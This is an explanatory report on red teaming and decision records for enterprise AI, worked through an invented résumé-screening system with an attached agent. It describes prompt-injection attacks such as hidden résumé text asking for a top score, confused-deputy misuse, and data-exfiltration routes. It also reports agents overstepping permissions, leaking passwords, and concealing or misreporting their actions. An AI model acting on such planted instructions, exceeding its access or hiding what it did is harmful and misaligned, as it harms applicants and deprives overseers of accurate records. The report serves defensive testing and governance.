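# Red Teaming and Decision Records in the Governance of Enterprise AI Systems

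## What red teaming and decision records are

Red teaming is authorised testing in which people or programs act as attackers or careless users to find the ways a system fails. A decision record is the evidence an organisation keeps about one decision that a system made or influenced, with enough detail for someone else to reconstruct the decision later. Companies use red teaming to learn how an AI system could fail, and decision records to establish afterwards what it did, who approved it and who acted on its output.

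Red teaming and decision records are both older than the AI systems they are now used to govern. Red teaming comes from military exercises and computer security, while decision records follow models from administrative law and auditing. Both practices matter most for consequential decisions, which determine a person's access to things such as work, credit, housing, insurance, education or care. The law sometimes requires records and review for these decisions.

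### The system and its parts

An enterprise AI system is a model used by an organisation, together with the instructions, data sources, tools, permissions and people around it. The model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. In many current systems it is a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The developer is the company that builds and supplies the system, and the deployer is the company that uses it in its own business.

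This report uses an invented employer as its example throughout. The employer receives 12,000 job applications a year, nearly fifty every working day, and has bought a hiring system built on a vendor's language model. The model scores each résumé against the job description and ranks the applicants, and recruiters see the ranking. An attached agent, a model that can act through other software, emails candidates and books interviews.

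In an indirect prompt injection, a system follows instructions hidden in material it reads. For example, a job applicant might add a line to a résumé, in white letters on a white background, instructing the model to award the highest score. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft's red team, describes the same kind of attack on an assistant that summarises email. A scammer's message contains a hidden instruction, and the assistant passes a malicious link to its user. The attack works because language models often have trouble distinguishing the system's own instructions from the data they are processing.

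In the hiring system, the attack requires other failures besides that weakness of the model. The software that extracts text from the résumé must also pass on words that no human reader would see, the recruiter must rely on the ranking without reading the résumé closely, and the agent must have permission to send an invitation that nobody has approved. Changing any of these conditions would stop the attack or reduce the harm.

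Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that most AI systems consist of one or more models inside many layers of ordinary software, and that a vulnerability in a complex system is unlikely to come from the model alone. Attackers exploit whichever layer is weakest. Components that are safe individually can interact to make the whole system vulnerable, but engineers can also build a secure system from insecure components by putting the right controls around them. Deployers have the most to gain from such controls, since they usually cannot retrain the vendor's model but can change much of what surrounds it.

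Many failures happen without an attacker. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, observe that problems with an automated decision often originate outside the model, in the purpose people use it for or in mistaken assumptions about its design and use. If the employer rewrites a job description but keeps the old scoring instructions, the model can follow those instructions perfectly and still rank the wrong applicants highest.

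Sinha and colleagues wrote a position paper and Cobbe and colleagues a conceptual one, so the view that most failures arise in the system as a whole rests on argument and practical experience, not a count of incidents. The view has a long history. The Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), a report to the US Department of Defense on computers shared by many users, treated security as a problem of system design. Its task force called for a combination of hardware, software, communication, physical, personnel and administrative safeguards, and warned that software safeguards alone were not sufficient.

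### From war games to AI

Accounts of where red teaming began differ, and the colour convention may well be older than the name. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussian forces and red for the enemy. Micah Zenko, who wrote a book on red teaming, said in an interview for The Parallax's *Why cybersecurity’s future may be in the hands of the devil’s advocate* that the term dates to the 1960s and comes from the red of the Soviet army. In the Cold War simulations that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran for the US government, the red team stood for the Soviet Union and the blue team for the United States.

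Computer security took up the idea under the name "tiger teams", which by the early 1970s were trying to break into computer systems to expose their flaws. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, noted that these teams had broken into both standard commercial systems and systems whose makers had supposedly modified them for security, and that no tiger team known to Anderson's panel had yet failed.

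According to Majumdar and colleagues, the US National Security Agency pioneered red teams for classified systems in the 1980s. After the attacks of September 2001, the practice spread through government agencies, and testers also began checking building locks and whether staff could be deceived, for instance by fraudulent emails.

AI red teaming is relatively recent. Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, at first to look for conventional security flaws and for ways to fool older machine-learning models. Majumdar and colleagues recall that when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term "red teaming" unless they had a background in the military or cybersecurity. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. Public bodies now take part too. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes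 one such effort in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

The meaning of "red teaming" has loosened over time. In *Organization Matters* (2025), a qualitative study of red teaming for generative AI, a practitioner who worked for an outside testing firm spoke of "simulating adversarial hackers", while a risk management expert compared the work to internet content moderation. Official usage varies too. *AI Red Teaming* (2024), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines it as third-party evaluation of safety and security. Read strictly, that definition would exclude Microsoft's team, which tests Microsoft's own products. ISO/IEC, the international standards bodies, registered a work item for a specification on AI red teaming in April 2025, and the German standards institute still listed it as a project in August 2026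 (DIN, *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*).

Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking, in which a team challenges a plan's assumptions before anyone carries it out, and that AI companies have narrowed it to hunting for flaws in models they have already built. In the older sense, the employer's red team could start by asking whether the employer should rank applicants by machine at all. This is a fair criticism of a company that tests only prompts, but it stretches the term to cover most of good management. The narrower sense of authorised testing is easier to plan and check in practice, provided the test covers the whole system.

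### Penetration tests, benchmarks and audits

People often use "red teaming" to mean penetration testing, benchmark evaluation or audit. The four have different purposes, and a company that mistakes one for another when buying will have a gap it does not know about.

Penetration testing is the practice closest to red teaming. One definition in the *penetration testing* entry of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) security glossary describes a method in which assessors, typically under specific constraints, try to defeat a system's security features. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *CHECK penetration testing*, describes it as a way to gain assurance about an IT system by attacking it with an adversary's tools and techniques.

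A security red team has a wider target. NIST's *red team* entry describes a group that emulates an adversary against an enterprise's security as a whole and also demonstrates what works for the defenders. NIST's catalogue of security controls, in the copy on the website ATO Pathways, adds attacks by email, telephone and personal conversation. AI red teaming is broader still because it doesn't assume hostile intent. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that their testers also play ordinary users who run into a failure by accident.

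A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which makes it good for comparing models, or versions of the same model. It can only measure harms that somebody has already thought of. Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish red teaming from safety benchmarking on this ground, since red teamers explore unfamiliar situations and can find categories of harm that no dataset yet covers. The potential for harm also depends on how a model is used. The same language model might help someone write stories or summarise patients' records, and a mistake in the records could do far more damage.

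An audit is a check of a system and its records against stated criteria by someone who did not build or run it. An auditor needs a criterion before starting, whereas a red teamer may find a problem that nobody had written a criterion for. A red team's finding can also become a benchmark item, and an auditor can check whether the company did the red teaming it had promised.

| Activity | What the company wants to learn | Example at the employer |
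|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | How could the system fail, by attack or by accident, and with what effect? | Can an applicant rise in the ranking by hiding text in a résumé? |
| Penetration test | Can a tester defeat the system's security within an agreed scope? | Can an outsider get into the database of applicants? |
| Benchmark evaluation | How well does a model perform on a fixed set of tasks? | How often does the model read employment dates correctly in 500 sample résumés? |
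| Audit | Do the system and its records meet stated criteria? | Did recruiters carry out the reviews that company policy requires? |

### Decisions about the system and decisions about people

"Documented decision process" can mean records of what people decided about the system, such as to buy it, to use it for some jobs and not for others, or to accept a weakness that testers found. These records belong in the system file, the standing documentation of the system's purpose, data, limits, tests, changes and approvals. Its other meaning is records of what the system decided, or helped to decide, about people. For a single applicant, such a decision record might hold the résumé as received, the version of the model and its instructions, the score and rank, what the recruiter saw and did, and the message the agent sent.

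Cobbe and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between information about how people designed and intended a system to operate and information about how it behaves in practice. They want both, as part of a wider approach they call reviewability. The employer has one system file, which changes when the system does, and adds 12,000 decision records a year. Its staff need the file to explain to a rejected applicant how the ranking is supposed to work, who judged the scoring fit for use, and on what evidence. They need the decision records to reproduce the scores and reconstruct what happened to that person's application. The version number and date link the two, because a score from March makes sense only alongside the instructions in force that month.

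The word "influenced" in the definition of a decision record covers systems like the employer's, which ranks applicants while recruiters choose whom to interview. If 300 people apply for a post and the recruiter opens only the first 30 résumés, the ranking has in effect rejected the other 270. Cobbe and colleagues likewise count a process as automated decision-making even if it only produces information on which a person bases a decision, in whole or in part.

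### Accountability

Companies often justify decision records by appeal to accountability, a word often used loosely as a term of approval. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration writing about the European Union, defines it more narrowly in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, an auditor or a journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as bad publicity, and the forum need not impose them itself. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, because that possibility distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information.

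Under this definition, publishing a description of the hiring system does not make the employer accountable. Bovens calls transparency a prerequisite for accountability but not enough for it, since transparency need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. The software cannot be the accountable actor in the employer's place, because Bovens's actor is a person or an organisation. Cobbe and colleagues apply the scheme to automated decisions and expect one system to have several actors: the managers who commission it, the developers who build it and the staff who use it. Each may owe an account to a different forum, and a regulator and a rejected applicant will need different information.

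A forum cannot do its work without the information. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian case in which an applicant tried to find out how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies. The applicant was refused because the system belonged to a third party and was protected by intellectual property rights. A deployer that relies on a vendor's model could likewise have to explain a decision using information that only the vendor holds.

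### Why a company needs both

A test can show what could go wrong, but finding no flaws proves little. Anderson wrote in 1972 that tiger teams can only reveal flaws, and that if they find none, the system's security remains unknown. Testers also cannot establish what happened to a real applicant on a given day, which is usually what a court or a complainant asks. Bovens describes accountability as retrospective, and the employer needs records to account for past decisions.

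Suppose the employer's testers discover in May that hidden white text can lift a weak résumé into the top tenth of the ranking. The employer will want to know whether any real applicant has done this. If it kept the original files with their scores, its staff can search the past year's applications for hidden text and score the affected ones again without it. They can't do this if the employer kept only the extracted text, where a hidden line looks like any other, or only the ranking, which contains no résumé text.

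Records without tests leave a different gap. They contain no trace of attacks nobody has tried yet, and even a successful attack can leave an ordinary-looking trail of a résumé, a high score, an invitation and an interview. Cobbe and colleagues call it "unwitting opacity" when the people responsible for a system don't think to record something because they don't realise it matters. Before the test in May, the employer had no particular reason to keep the original résumé files once the software had extracted their text, but now it does.

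## Choosing what to test, who tests it and under what rules

A company can't test every AI system it uses against every possible failure, so it has to choose. A practical order is to list the AI systems in use, map what each can read and do, write a threat model, rank the scenarios in it, and agree the rules of the exercise. A threat model is a written statement of who might cause harm through a system, how, and what would be lost. Mistakes carry forward, so if the employer's inventory leaves out the agent that emails candidates, nobody will write a scenario about it.

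### Listing the systems

In December 2025 NIST published a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI. According to the law firm Covington's summary, *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an inventory of AI systems should cover models, agents, data, the programming interfaces and keys that connect them, and their permissions. The National Law Review adds that NIST wants maps of how data moves through AI systems from end to end. NIST also expects organisations to make a person responsible for an AI system's actions, so each inventory entry needs a named owner.

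The first version of the inventory will probably be incomplete, because staff use tools that nobody approved. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) reports on interviews that Amazon Web Services (AWS) held with 154 executives at 128 organisations. Some of those organisations still applied reviews designed for six-month IT programmes to work that takes days. When a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking for it. These are executives' impressions, collected by a company that sells AI services, but the explanation is plausible. At the employer, a recruiter might paste résumés into a public chatbot for quick summaries, and an inventory built from purchase records would not include that use.

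Agents are easier to control because they need credentials to reach other software. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends a registry of agents that staff periodically compare with the agents actually running. Any agent missing from the registry should get no access. An unlisted agent then stops working, which gives whoever depends on it a reason to report it.

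### Mapping what each system can read and do

For each system, the map should show what it reads, who can add text to those sources, what actions it can take, and with whose permissions. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest assuming that a language model given untrusted input can produce any output, and that any private information in its input may appear in its output. Testers should look hardest at places where a system handles text from untrusted sources and can also access private data or take actions.

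In the hiring system, applicants write the résumés that the model scores, and anyone who has the agent's address can write to it. The agent sends messages in the employer's name and changes recruiters' calendars. If it also searches recruiters' mailboxes for replies, an email from one candidate could lead it to disclose an email from another.

The map should record the permissions the software actually has, which may be wider than its job requires. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings, not only those of the person asking. They also describe the "confused deputy" problem, in which a user with little access manipulates an agent with broad access into doing what the user could not do directly. The timing of permission checks also matters, because if the software checks only at start-up, an agent may go on using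 access that the company has since withdrawn.

### Writing the threat model

Microsoft's red team breaks each scenario into five parts, a scheme Bullwinkel and colleagues call an ontology. The system is the whole model or application under test. The actor is the person the testers imitate, who may be hostile or harmless. The techniques are what the actor does. Microsoft divides them into tactics (the broad stages of an attack, such as reconnaissance), techniques proper (the methods used at each stage) and procedures (the exact steps someone else would need to reproduce the attack). The weakness is the flaw that lets the techniques succeed, and the impact is the resulting harm.

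Impact comes last in the scheme, but Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting there and working backwards, since a team that starts from attack methods is more likely to produce findings unrelated to real harm. The employer might start with three harms, each of which leads back to a different actor: an unsuitable applicant takes an interview place, a suitable applicant's application goes unread, and applicants' private details reach someone who shouldn't have them.

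| Part | Applicant who hides instructions | Ordinary applicant who is misjudged | Recruiter with too much access |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Text extraction, scoring model, ranking, agent | Text extraction, scoring model, ranking | Agent, applicant database, recruiters' accounts |
| Actor | A dishonest outsider | An honest outsider | An insider, whether curious, careless or malicious |
| Techniques | Adds white text telling the model to give the top score | Sends a normal résumé with two columns and a career break | Asks the agent about applicants for posts the recruiter doesn't handle |
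| Weakness | Extraction keeps the hidden text, the model follows it, and the agent can send invitations without approval | Extraction mixes up the columns, and the scoring instructions count the break against the applicant | The agent uses its own broad permissions instead of the recruiter's |
| Impact | A weaker applicant takes an interview place | A qualified applicant ranks too low for anyone to read | Private details leak, or someone alters or deletes applications |

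The ordinary applicant is the easiest of the three to overlook because they aren't attacking the system. Yet Bullwinkel and colleagues judge that harmful content is probably worse when a harmless user triggers it by accident than when an attacker elicits it deliberately. Microsoft's team tested an image generator with prompts about people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" that didn't specify gender. They sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the genders in the pictures by hand. The employer could run a similar test with pairs of résumés that differ only in a career break, scoring each pair repeatedly because a model's output can vary between runs.

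Insiders are also easy to miss, and Majumdar and colleagues note that most AI experts fail to consider them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a malicious insider who asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to, even though the insider is outside the privileged IT group. Similarly, a recruiter could ask the hiring agent to book Thursday's interviews and clear out the rejected applications, and the employer would lose its decision records.

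### What the common catalogues add

Published catalogues of attacks and risks are most useful after this first draft, for finding what its writers overlooked. A team that starts from a catalogue tends to test whatever is in it.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a knowledge base of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems, with countermeasures and case studies. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that a recent project added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. A filter separates mature threats from emerging ones, which helps a small team decide where to begin. ATLAS also gives testers common names, which makes different firms' findings easier to compare. Microsoft's team uses those names where it can. Because ATLAS catalogues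 adversaries' behaviour, it does not naturally cover failures that involve no attacker, such as those affecting an honest applicant with a two-column résumé.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes shorter lists. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the 2026 list for language-model applications, in order: prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency (more functions, permissions or autonomy than a system's task needs), supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption, misinformation, hidden context exposure, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (the numerical forms in which systems store text for searching), and improper output handling.

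OWASP (2026) checked its experts' ranking against thousands of real incidents, and the two did not always agree. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes the low count to companies working hard to stop these attacks, so that fewer successful ones reach public databases. That may be right, but attacks may also go unnoticed, or practitioners may overrate the threat. The model reads résumés written by strangers, which gives the employer a better reason to test for hidden instructions than the ranking does.

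OWASP (2025) drew on more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies for a separate list of ten risks for agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes each one. An attacker may hijack an agent's goal, misuse its tools, abuse its identity and privileges, compromise components it depends on, make it run unexpected code, or poison its memory. Messages between agents may be insecure, and one failure may cause others. People may trust an agent too readily, and an agent may go rogue, acting on its own or concealing what it does. Sotiropoulos and colleagues name an example for six of the ten. The entry on trust has none, but the employer should take seriously the danger it describes, that a confident, polished explanation may persuade a person to approve a harmful action. For example, a recruiter who reads a fluent paragraph on why an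 applicant scored 91 may never open the résumé.

The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, sorts the risks of agents into five categories:

- Privilege: an agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals its credentials.
- Design and configuration: the set-up is insecure, for instance because an outside component came with permissions nobody reviewed.
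- Behaviour: an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or an attacker manipulates it.
- Structure: errors spread between connected agents and tools.
- Accountability: nobody can work out which component or decision caused an action.

Two of these categories cover risks that a list of attacks would miss. Behaviour covers failures with no attacker. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a case in August 2026 in which an AI assistant booked gym classes for its user beyond the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. The accountability category includes poor records, such as fragmented logs, as a risk in themselves.

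The agencies note that ATLAS and OWASP's 2025 language-model list concentrate on weaknesses of language models and may miss some attacks specific to agents. That gap has narrowed now that OWASP has its agentic list and MITRE has added techniques for agents. The gap on fairness is wider. OWASP's misinformation entry comes closest, covering wrong output that looks credible enough to influence a decision, and the agencies mention bias in passing. Neither would reveal that the employer's scoring instructions penalise parents who took two years off, so people who know hiring have to write that scenario.

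The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Booking a room for a candidate whom a recruiter has already chosen might qualify, but the employer would find it much harder to defend having the agent invite people because they ranked near the top.

### Ranking the scenarios

There will be more scenarios than there is time to test. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and the same criteria work for scenarios. Scenario classifications are rough judgements made before anyone has evidence, so they shouldn't be confused with the severity ratings that testers later give to findings.

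Suppose text extraction garbles 2 per cent of résumés, affecting 240 applicants a year, few of whom would find out. Perhaps a few dozen applicants would try hidden text. Recruiters might misuse the agent even less often, but one request could expose all 12,000 applications, and the leak could not be undone. On those guesses, the employer has good reason to test for all three problems, and to begin with garbled résumés because that test takes little effort.

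Some companies classify whole systems by risk before they choose scenarios to test. Markovic describes a classification tree at Bradesco, a Brazilian bank, that sorts uses of AI by whether they involve personal data, whether they run live or in batches, and whether a person must stay involved. Each combination has a risk level and a set of controls. The hiring system's use of personal data would be enough to rank it as high risk.

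Drawing on Microsoft's experience, Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend testing simple attacks first, since real attackers tend to prefer them. They cite a study of 100 web pages that may have been designed to fool a machine-learning detector of fraudulent sites, in which the attackers relied on tricks such as cropping and stretching logos. They also advise leaving out attacks that require an ability the model lacks. For example, a small model that can't read encoded text won't follow instructions written in it. The system file should list the scenarios the employer left out and the reasons, because a later reader will otherwise assume they were tested and no problems were found.

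### Who should test

Internal testers know how the system works, can come back after each fix, and already have access to confidential data. But they may share the assumptions of the colleagues who set it up and be reluctant to embarrass them. Outsiders bring a fresh view and experience from other companies, and their report carries more weight with a regulator or a customer, but they cost more and may spend part of a short contract learning how the business hires people. A mixture makes sense for most deployers, with staff running frequent small tests and an outside team examining the riskiest systems. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend regular third-party reviews of systems with privileged access.

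The skills in the team matter at least as much as who employs it. Majumdar and colleagues propose that technical staff look for weaknesses in the model, policy experts for conflicts with regulation, ethicists for conflicts of values, and domain specialists for real-world effects. They cite research finding that most company employees who do red teaming have limited knowledge of linguistic, cultural, historical, legal or ethical matters. A security specialist can show that hidden text raises a score, but may miss an error that an experienced recruiter would probably notice, such as the model mistaking a foreign nursing qualification for a short course.

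Bullwinkel and colleagues found the same limit when they used language models as judges. The models did well at simple tasks such as spotting hate speech, but were less reliable in specialised fields, where the team needed human experts. Language raises a similar problem. Microsoft tested a model in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Its later training had been only in English, but its refusals and resistance to manipulation carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. This is reassuring about safety, but it doesn't show that a model would score a Spanish résumé fairly.

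People from the groups a system affects can suggest failures that neither specialists nor recruiters would think of. The employer could pay a few job seekers to apply for invented jobs and describe what happened. The group could include people who use screen readers or have gaps in their work history, and none of them would need to know anything about AI.

### How much access, and to which copy

Testers with outside-only access see what an applicant sees: a form, an upload button and perhaps an email from the agent. They can realistically test whether an outsider could succeed. Testers with full access also see the instructions, logs, permissions and sometimes the model's internal workings, so they can find more in the same number of days and explain the cause. A deployer can rarely offer all of this, since most commercial systems don't expose the model's internals. Bullwinkel and colleagues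 consider this less of a handicap than it sounds, because simple methods often work as well as those that need such access, and sometimes better. The employer could have testers attack as applicants first, then give them the scoring instructions and logs for a second round.

It is safer to start with a separate test copy, where testers can flood the system with false applications and let the agent misbehave without a message reaching a real candidate. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend testing agents in isolated environments before they go into service. They also caution that existing evaluations only partly reflect real conditions and that agents may behave differently while under evaluation. A copy with a tidy database and fresh permissions may not show faults that have built up in the live system. But in a live test, an invented applicant can push a real one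 down the ranking. The employer would do best to run nearly all tests on a copy with the same versions and permissions as the live system, then confirm a few results on the live system using a job that is not open to the public.

### When to test

Red teaming can begin before a system is built. Majumdar and colleagues divide a system's life into seven stages (inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement) and propose different questions for each. At the design stage, for example, a team considers how people might game the system or rely on it too much.

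Once a system is running, a company can test it on fixed dates or whenever something changes. Scheduled tests are easy to budget for and remember, and they can account for outside changes, such as new attacks. ATLAS now has monthly releases, so a threat model from last spring will already lack some techniques. But a system tested every January may have changed substantially by March.

Any change to the model, instructions, tools or data should trigger a new test. A better model isn't necessarily safer. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the larger models in Microsoft's Phi-3 series generally followed instructions better, which may also make them easier to manipulate, and larger models can often read encodings that smaller ones can't. If the vendor upgrades the model behind the hiring system, an attack that failed in January might succeed in March even though the employer changed nothing.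 The contract should therefore require the vendor to announce changes. The response can be proportionate to the change. A reworded scoring instruction requires a rerun of saved tests, while new access to payroll data requires a new threat model.

### The written authorisation

Authorisation distinguishes a test from an attack, so testers should have it before they start, signed by someone with authority over the system.

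| Matter to settle | What the employer's authorisation could provide |
|---|---|
| Scope | Testers may attack the test copy and its agent from 1 to 12 June. The vendor's servers and staff's private accounts are off limits. |
| Personal data | Testers use invented résumés. If they come across a real one, they stop, make no copy and report it. |
| Stopping conditions | Work stops if a message reaches a real candidate, a real score changes, or another customer's data appears. A named manager can halt the test at any hour. |
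| Reporting line | Testers report urgent findings the same day to the head of security and the system's owner, and the rest in a final report. |
| Vendor consent | The vendor agrees in writing to the dates, methods and accounts. |
| Legal protection | The employer will not sue or discipline testers for work within the scope, and covers outside testers' liability for it. |

The red team's findings should go beyond the manager who bought the system, because that manager has the most to lose from a bad result. They also have to reach someone who can fix the problems. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams develop the remedies.

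Deployers are most likely to overlook vendor consent and legal protection. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend red teaming but address neither. The employer can authorise attacks on its own accounts and software, but not on computers that belong to the vendor or its hosting company. Laws such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 depend largely on whether access was authorised, so permission from the wrong party may offer little protection. A vendor that detects a burst of manipulative prompts may also suspend the account, which would halt recruitment. The employer's promise not to sue binds only the employer, so testers need a separate assurance from the vendor. Neither company can prevent a prosecutor from bringing charges.

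Some exercises also strain the testers. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that people who probe for harmful content may see a lot of it, and they want testers to be able to step away and have mental health support. A hiring system is unlikely to produce much disturbing content, but a tester who spends a week drawing out insults about disabled applicants should be free to hand over the work without giving a reason.

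## Finding the weaknesses

The fullest public account of this kind of testing comes from Microsoft. In January 2025 Bullwinkel and colleagues described more than 80 operations on over 100 generative AI products, which their team had carried out since 2021. Some of the products were models that customers reach through a cloud service. The others were systems with a model inside them, including copilots (assistants within other software), plugins and applications. Over the years the team did more testing for harm to users, such as offensive or dangerous content. It drew eight lessons:

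1. Learn what the system can do and where people will use it.
2. Try simple attacks, because breaking an AI system rarely takes advanced mathematics.
3. Don't treat safety benchmarking as a substitute for red teaming.
4. Use automation to cover more of the possible failures.
5. Keep people involved, for their judgement, cultural knowledge and emotional intelligence.
6. Expect harms to users to be common and hard to measure.
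7. Look for old security problems as well as new ones, since language models can make the old ones worse.
8. Accept that the work never ends.

The paper argues that the work of finding weaknesses never ends, because an attacker with enough resources can break any system and defenders can only make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. It gives lessons and selected cases but does not count the weaknesses the team found or missed, so it is better evidence of how to test than of how often products fail.

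### Hidden instructions

Indirect prompt injection can arise wherever a system reads text that outsiders wrote. A tester uses the map of what the system reads to plant a harmless instruction in each place an outsider could write to, then checks whether the system's behaviour changes.

Deciding what counts as proof of a successful attack takes care. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) reports 14,560 attack runs against an agent system, scored by two methods. The methods nearly agreed on complete successes, at 5.6 and 5.3 per cent of runs, but one found partial compliance in 2.0 per cent and the other in 7.3 per cent. Under the first method, the hostile text reached the model in another 21.6 per cent of runs, with no evidence that it had any effect. Those runs are worth reviewing, but they aren't successful attacks.

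Testers also need to know whether a victim would notice an attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) describes a public competition in which most attacks had to pass two checks. A program verified that the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's final message concealed it. In one scenario, the attacker had to make an email-sorting agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from its summary, so that the user would miss the deadline.

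For the hiring system, the employer's testers could invent 40 résumés, from plainly unsuitable to excellent, for a fictional job and make three versions of each. The first has no hidden text. The second has a hidden line asking for a high score. The third has a hidden line of the same length about the weather, to show whether extra text alone changes the score. Scoring every version ten times gives 1,200 results.

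The testers should submit the files through the form that applicants use. Pasting the text straight into the model would skip the extraction software, which might have removed the hidden line. For each file, they record whether the line survived extraction, whether the score and rank rose, and whether the agent sent an invitation. The attack works if the planted versions consistently score higher than both the clean and the weather versions. Testers should also check whether any explanation beside the score mentions the hidden line.

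The nearest published experiment, *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), tested instructions planted in artificial documents that models then turned into compliance records. The attacks succeeded 89.7 per cent of the time against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, 55.8 per cent against GPT-4o and 10.7 per cent against Claude Sonnet 5. Attempts to override Claude Sonnet 5's instructions never worked, and attempts to make it leave something out worked 5 per cent of the time, so other kinds of attack must have raised its average. The employer should therefore try several kinds of planted instruction on the exact model that its vendor supplies.

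### Access the system doesn't need

Agents usually get excessive permissions because it is quicker to give them a broad account than to work out what they need. Testers compare the permissions an agent holds with those it has used in the past month, then try to make it use the unused ones. At the employer, a tester could log in as a recruiter for warehouse jobs and ask the agent about applicants for a finance job.

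An agent's reply is weak evidence of whether an attack succeeded. The agent can report that it deleted a file when it did nothing, or refuse a request after it has already fetched the record. Testers can confirm what it did from the logs of the database, calendar or mail server involved.

A narrow permission can give an attacker much wider access. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent*, reports that researchers needed only one edit permission to create a rogue agent in Google's AI platform, and that one compromised agent could take over all the others in the same project. Excess access can also cause harm without an attacker. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it searched the computer's stored settings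 and exposed working passwords.

### Leaks of confidential data

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, uses the phrase "lethal trifecta" for the conditions that let an attacker steal data through an AI system: access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send information out. The hiring agent meets all three.

Some leaks require only access to private data and a way to send it out. Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) covers a simulation by Cyberhaven, a data security company. The agents had permission to publish material externally, and they disclosed confidential information in 87 of 100 business tasks. Cyberhaven sells protection against such leaks and designed the tasks, so the figure is a poor estimate of how often real agents leak. The simulation does show that an agent can disclose secrets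 during normal work.

The usual way to trace a leak is to plant a marker, an invented piece of data that exists nowhere else. The newsletter article *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) summarises an experiment by Dragos, a cybersecurity company. Between July and November 2026, its researchers sent about two million prompts to popular AI services, each containing a unique web address and fake credentials. Outsiders later visited the addresses and used some of the credentials. A company that examined only its own system's replies would have missed this, because the leak occurred on the suppliers' side.

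The employer could create a fictitious applicant with a unique telephone number and address, then try to obtain those details by writing from another candidate's email account. A reply containing the number would prove a leak. Testers should also watch network traffic. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports flaws that let attackers use prompt injection to extract customer records from Salesforce's agents. The data left through the system that computers use to look up internet addresses, so someone reading only the agent's messages would not see the leak.

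### Ordinary software flaws

The software around a model can have the same faults as any other software, such as outdated components, unchecked input and passwords left in code. Testers look for them with conventional methods. They identify the components and their versions, check for known flaws, and send malformed files to anything that accepts uploads. These faults are usually easier to prove than other weaknesses, because a software flaw tends to produce the same result each time.

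Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an AI application that processed video with an old version of FFmpeg, a widely used video program. That version had a flaw called server-side request forgery, which lets an outsider make a server send requests on the outsider's behalf. An attacker could have used a specially prepared video to make the service contact internal resources that the attacker had no right to reach. The product team updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without network access. Prompting the model would not have revealed the flaw, nor would a better model have fixed it. The employer's résumé reader faces a similar risk because it opens 12,000 files a year from people the employer has never met.

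### False or harmful output

A language model can write a false sentence as fluently as a true one. Testers look for false output by asking questions they already know the answers to and comparing the replies with the source. If the hiring system produces a summary stating that an applicant has no forklift licence, but the licence is on page two of the résumé, the summary and the résumé together prove the error.

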